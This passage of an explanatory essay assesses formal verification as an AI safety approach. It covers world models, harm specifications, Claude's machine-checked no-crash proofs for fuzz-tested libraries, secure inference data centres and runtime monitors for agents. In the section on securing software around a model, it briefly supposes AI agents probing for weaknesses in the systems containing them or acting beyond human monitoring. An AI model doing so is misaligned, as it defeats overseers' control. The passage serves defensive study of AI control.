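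So in late 2026 the best-funded programme of this kind is mainly proving properties of software. More broadly, Ammann still wants tools that can describe continuous, random and partly unknown systems, and that can certify a neural controller together with a runtime monitor and a simpler backup controller. The neural controller can remain unproven as long as the monitor provably hands over to the backup in time. Nobody has yet used these tools to guarantee the behaviour of a general-purpose AI.

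### No adequate model of the world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares guaranteed safe AI with structural engineering. Engineers use physical models to calculate the forces on a bridge and estimate its tolerances. He points out that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond this, because it adds a formal safety specification and its proponents hope for very strong proofs. A bridge also has relatively few ways to fail, and people have measured its materials for a century or more. A general-purpose AI can do harm through computers, markets, laboratories or conversation, and no model comes close to covering all of these.

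The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues propose can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification, and it can allow every possibility where the facts are unknown. For example, an AI that only schedules power stations needs a model of the grid rather than of the whole world. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare incoming observations with the model while the system runs, and raise an alarm when they disagree.

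This is a good reply for narrow systems, although even those take considerable work. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry to model its supply chains. The reply is weak for a general assistant, because a monitor can detect a mismatch only after it appears, which may be too late, and leaving out irrelevant facts requires knowing which facts are irrelevant. Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would make such modelling much easier in time. Recent successes with code don't test that claim, because a program's "world" is a processor and an operating system that people designed and documented.

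### No specification of harm

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the testing library Hypothesis, distinguishes four levels in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation, and reality. A proof usually connects the specification to the implementation, and each of the other two gaps is hard to close. Even ordinary software seldom has a specification, which is the point of Mike Dodds's Galois article *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025). "Do no harm" is much harder to specify than the behaviour of a file server, because a formula for it would have to define which harms count, over what period, and compared with what.

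Ammann partly answers the last of these questions by proposing an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Some patients will die whatever a tool that schedules hospital treatment does, so the tool would fail any specification that simply forbids deaths. A relative limit would instead require it not to make deaths more likely. However, the world model must then also predict what would have happened without the AI.

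Defenders add that a specification need not capture all human values. It could forbid a few disasters, such as a blackout or the release of a pathogen, and leave the rest to other methods. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which Ammann treats as a social problem as well as a technical one. Her programme funds work on how groups of people with different attitudes to risk can agree on a specification. She also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so people will need to audit these.

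AI can draft specifications as well as proofs, but the results so far are discouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language into formal notation are mostly correct in form but often wrong in meaning. For example, the rule "get approval before emailing a customer's data to anyone outside the company" might be translated into a well-formed formula that requires only some earlier approval. A single approval in January would then permit every such email for the rest of the year, and a verifier would still prove compliance, giving false assurance.

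### Physical uncertainty

Dickson's other main objection is that proofs concern symbols, while harm happens in the physical world. Sensors drift, parts wear out, people tamper with machines, and nobody can measure the starting state of a complex system exactly. A proof about a design therefore doesn't automatically hold for every machine built from it, and each one needs inspection for as long as it runs.

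The usual reply is to include these uncertainties in the perturbation set and to ask for a probability instead of certainty. Aviation works this way, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for high confidence. The proof for the car in the crosswind allows for a sensor error of up to 0.25 metres. If tests show that the sensor exceeds that limit once in a million readings, then at ten readings a second it would do so about every 28 hours, and from that moment the proof no longer applies. The car may well stay on the road anyway, but the guarantee now depends on the measured error rate as well as the proof.

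There is some good evidence that proofs can hold up in real machines. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers put formally verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), into vehicles such as a manned helicopter. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attack by professional testers. However, those proofs concerned the vehicles' software, so they support the claim that a machine can be hard to hack, but not the broader claim that it will do no harm.

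The objections still allow guarantees about limited systems, where people can measure the uncertainties and agree on what counts as failure. They count heavily against Tegmark and Omohundro's broader claim that proof can make any AI safe, because nobody can prove that a program meets a requirement that no one has managed to state.

### Claude's proofs about compiled code

Until recently, the labour required was an equally serious objection, because verified operating systems and compilers took teams of experts years to complete. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published results that largely remove this objection for one class of properties. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180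 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) explains that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software.

OSS-Fuzz works by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. The researchers turned these existing tests into specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which Claude proved for 239 entry points:

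for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

A 64-megabyte file has more than 500 million bits, so there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, and fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. The researchers also avoided most of the specification problem, since almost everyone agrees that a library should not crash, and the existing tests showed where to check.

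The proofs are about the machine instructions that the compiler produced, so a compiler fault cannot invalidate them. A Russian-language report by the technology site OpenNET (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, written for the proof checker Rocq. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The proofs are too long for a person to read, but nobody has to, because Rocq checks every step. ARIA made the same point in its funding call, that using AI for speed does not require trusting it.

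While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A failed proof attempt is still useful when it exposes a bug, just as a complete verifier is useful when it returns a counterexample.

The guarantees apply only to the tested entry points, and an application may call the same library in other ways. They also depend on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, an instruction set far less common in servers and personal computers than x86. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering an entire x86 program running under Linux, which he believes is the first of its kind to be published.

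Not crashing is also a weak property, since a library that unpacked every file incorrectly could still satisfy it. Proving that output is correct takes a fuller specification, which sometimes already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude was also used to prove that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Engineers had written that standard 30 years earlier for other reasons.

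Another project also suggests how far costs have fallen. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person describes directing a group of AI agents to build a verified system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. That person specialises in formal methods and does not claim that others could do the same. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that systems with the label can still have bugs. The label is informative only if it comes with the property that was proved and the assumptions behind the proof.

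### Securing the software around a model

Proofs that take little effort are valuable for AI safety because a model depends on a great deal of ordinary software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its reasons include the possibility that AI agents will act in ways people cannot fully monitor, or will look for weaknesses in the systems that contain them. A proof can remove a whole class of bugs at once, while finding and patching them one at a time is a poor defence against an agent that can search for them continuously.

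RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies this principle to the design of a whole facility. To protect the model's weights and its users' data, it divides the data centre into zones connected by physically one-way links and formally verified protocols. Builders could start now with proven technology. But the design requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

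None of this verifies what the model decides. The software that runs a language model treats its weights as a large file of numbers, so a proof that the software never crashes and never mixes up two customers' data holds for any weights in the permitted format. The proof would remain valid if someone replaced the model with a malicious one of the same design. Proofs about the tools an agent uses have the same limit. A verified email program will deliver stolen passwords as reliably as any other message.

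Verified software can still limit the damage by enforcing rules about which actions an agent may take. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls such runtime monitoring the most mature part of the field and the only approach shown to work in production. The guarantees from monitoring usually cover a single action or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out customer transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. For example, an agent may cancel a customer's flight, which the rules allow, but the monitor may then block the replacement booking, leaving the customer without a flight.
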